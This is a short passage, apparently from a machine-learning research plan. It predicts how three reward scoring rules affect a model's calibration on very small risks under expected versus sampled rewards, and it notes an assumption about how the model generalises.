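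These predictions apply to runs that train on the expected reward. If the reward is instead computed from random outcomes, all three rules should do badly on the smallest risks, because a single outcome provides the same information under each rule. Correcting a tenfold understatement of a 0.01% risk would take about 49,000 cases with that level of risk. None of the rules rewards hedging, so if all three models hedged equally, the cause would probably be the starting model or the prompt.

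The predictions also rely on the assumption that a model learns each level of risk separately, which may be wrong. A model might learn from the ordinary questions alone to report whatever number it has calculated, and then do the same for a risk of 0.01%. All three models would then be accurate on the records that allow a calculation, and the choice of rule would matter only where the model has to learn the risk from its rewards.
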